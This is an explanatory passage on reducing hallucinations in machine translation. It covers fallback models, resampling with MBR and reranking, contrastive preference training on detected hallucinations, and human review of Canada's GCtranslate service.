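A service can send the flagged source to a different model instead of retrying the same one. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this in 2023 on hallucinations from the M2M models and SMaLL100. They first used these models as fallbacks for one another and measured the reversal rate, the share of one model's hallucinations that disappeared when another model translated the same source.

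When an M2M model served as the fallback, it reversed oscillatory hallucinations more often than detached ones. The M2M models share training data, so they have likely learned the same false associations. The largest M2M model was particularly poor at reversing detached hallucinations from SMaLL100, which had learned from its translations. As a fallback, SMaLL100 was better at reversing detached hallucinations than oscillatory ones. Its more balanced training data and different design probably made it more useful than a larger M2M model.

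The team then tried fallbacks from outside the family: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Oscillatory hallucinations almost disappeared, and translation quality rose well above what the related models achieved, most of all in low-resource languages. In low- and medium-resource languages, NLLB generally did better than the GPT models, which still beat the M2M fallbacks. The GPT models may have done well partly because they had seen the test sentences in training.

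The evidence for detached hallucinations is less direct. Outsiders had no access to the GPT models' source contribution, so the team reported COMET scores and repetition rates for these fallbacks. The higher COMET scores suggest that many detached hallucinations disappeared too, but don't give a count.

### Resampling from an LLM

A service that uses an LLM can get new candidates by sampling again, which reversed almost all the LLM hallucinations in the 2023 tests on damaged sentences. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg made a larger comparison on ordinary text, generating 40 new translations of each sentence in their development set on which ALMA had hallucinated. The best setting used epsilon sampling, which here excluded any token with a probability below 0.02.

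They tried two ways of choosing among the candidates. Reranking picks the one that scores best against the source. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding ignores the source in its basic form and picks the candidate most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

If 35 of the 40 candidates are about windows and 5 are about hotel staff, MBR should choose one about windows. MBR fails if most of the candidates contain the same mistake.

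The table gives the percentage of hallucinations that each method removed, including a fallback to NLLB. The last three rows use epsilon sampling.

| Replacement method | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to NLLB | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 86.9 | 96.5 |
| MBR with LaBSE | 97.1 | 100 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 98.1 | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
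| Reranking with LaBSE | 99.5 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 |

All the methods worked well. Reranking with COMET-QE was again decent, leaving an average of 1.7% of the hallucinations, but LaBSE was better, leaving 0.4%. The fallback model did worst on Chinese, the language in which NLLB hallucinated most. It left about 285 of the 2,178 hallucinations, while LaBSE reranking left about 13, so a fallback that differs from the main model can still be a poor choice for a particular language.

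The evaluation used BLASER both to identify hallucinations and to check whether the replacements had removed them. A replacement that scored just above 2.5 counted as a removal, so some of the replacements may still be bad translations. The DeHallucinator test was much smaller, but people judged its results.

Some LLM systems now generate several candidates for every input instead of waiting for an alarm. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) sampled candidates from ALMA and NLLB and used quality estimation to choose among them. For another system, Yaraku Translate, it was hard to get candidates that were both varied and good by sampling, so the paper used diverse beam search, which divides the search into groups (16 here) and pushes them towards different translations.

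*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that translates each document eight times in sequence. After the first draft, the model receives the original request, its latest translation and an instruction to improve it. A reranker then chooses among the eight versions. Refining drafts needs fewer samples than generating them independently, but the model might copy a hallucination from one draft into the next.

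Translating every document eight times avoids the need for a threshold and can also improve ordinary translations. But a million documents would require eight million translations, compared with about 1.1 million if the system translated each document once and generated ten alternatives only for the 1% that a detector flagged.

### Training on detected hallucinations

Replacing flagged translations at translation time requires the service to run a detector on every translation, and users wait longer whenever the model has to retranslate. To avoid this, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg ran the detector and the replacement method in advance and used the results to train the model not to hallucinate.

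They had ALMA translate about 27 million English sentences, including 2 million into Chinese, where hallucinations were common, and 10 million into German, where they were rare. BLASER flagged the hallucinations, and LaBSE reranking supplied a replacement for each. After dropping cases where BLASER also flagged the replacement, they had 16,612 examples, or about one for every 1,600 sentences translated. Each example contains a source $x$, a preferred translation $y_p$ and the model's own hallucination $y_d$. The process needs no human labels beyond the checks used to set the threshold.

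The training method, contrastive preference optimisation, minimises the sum of two losses. In its standard form, for a model that gives a translation the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the loss for one example is

$$-\log \pi(y_p \mid x) \;-\; \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_p \mid x)}{\pi(y_d \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term rewards the model for making the good translation probable, and the second for making it more probable than the hallucination. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the ratio counts. With $\beta = 1$, the second term is 0.69 if the two translations are equally probable and 0.11 if the good one is nine times as probable. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality, which helped slightly.

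Training on these examples alone cut the hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005% but lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8. Adding the general preference data from ALMA's original training raised COMET to 81.6 and kept the rate at 0.005%. Across the five languages, hallucinations in the test set fell from 2,994 to 120. Detecting and replacing the original model's hallucinations at translation time would have left 38, so training achieved most of the benefit without the extra work for each translation.

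Both parts of the loss were necessary. With only the first, the average rate on the development set was 0.078%, and hallucinations became more common in Czech, German and Icelandic. With only the second, the model hallucinated on more than one in six sentences in Russian, 83,836 in all. The second part depends only on the ratio of the two translations' probabilities, so a model can satisfy it by making both translations improbable, as long as the hallucination's probability drops further. The model can then produce some third, worse output.

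Relaxing the detector's threshold from a BLASER score of 2.5 to 2.75 gave more training examples, but the resulting model hallucinated more than three times as often (0.018%). The additional examples probably included many ordinary bad translations, which taught the model less about hallucinations.

The improvement carried over to languages without any hallucination examples. For Spanish, French and Italian, the average rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%, though the French rate was still 0.077%. In the five original languages, the rate also fell when measured with the repetition rule, which was not used to select the training data. This is evidence that the model did not merely learn to score well on BLASER, but it doesn't extend to fluent hallucinations. The method needs a detector that works in the target language, so it is hardest to apply where hallucinations are most common.

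### Human review in a government service

Canada's federal government relies on its staff to check the output of GCtranslate, a tool that its Translation Bureau developed for English and French. Public Services and Procurement Canada's user presentation, *GCtranslate*, tells staff to review all translations carefully. It describes the tool as suitable for informal emails and personal notes, but recommends professional revision where errors could have serious consequences, as in laws, contracts and health advisories. The presentation describes no automatic detector. Its example of an error, "Bin" translated as *Poubelle* (rubbish bin), is an ordinary mistranslation rather than a pathological one.

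The Government of Canada's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* similarly recommends that a professional review the AI translation or translate the whole text from scratch if errors could, for example, endanger someone's health or lead to legal action. The decision to review depends on the document's purpose instead of a detector's score, so even a fluent hallucination should reach a reviewer if the document is important enough.

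After GCtranslate launched in one department in June 2025, it had about 800 users and translated about a million words a day. Each user therefore had around 1,250 words each day, which a person can reasonably check. By June 2026 it had translated over 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Translators assess the quality of its translations, and the government plans to retrain the model periodically on professionally prepared data.

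At 20 words per sentence, 300 million words is 15 million sentences. If the tool hallucinated on 0.02% of them, it would produce about 3,000 hallucinations. A reviewer who compares each sentence with its source should notice most of these, but one who reads only the translation could easily accept a fluent sentence that is unrelated to the source.
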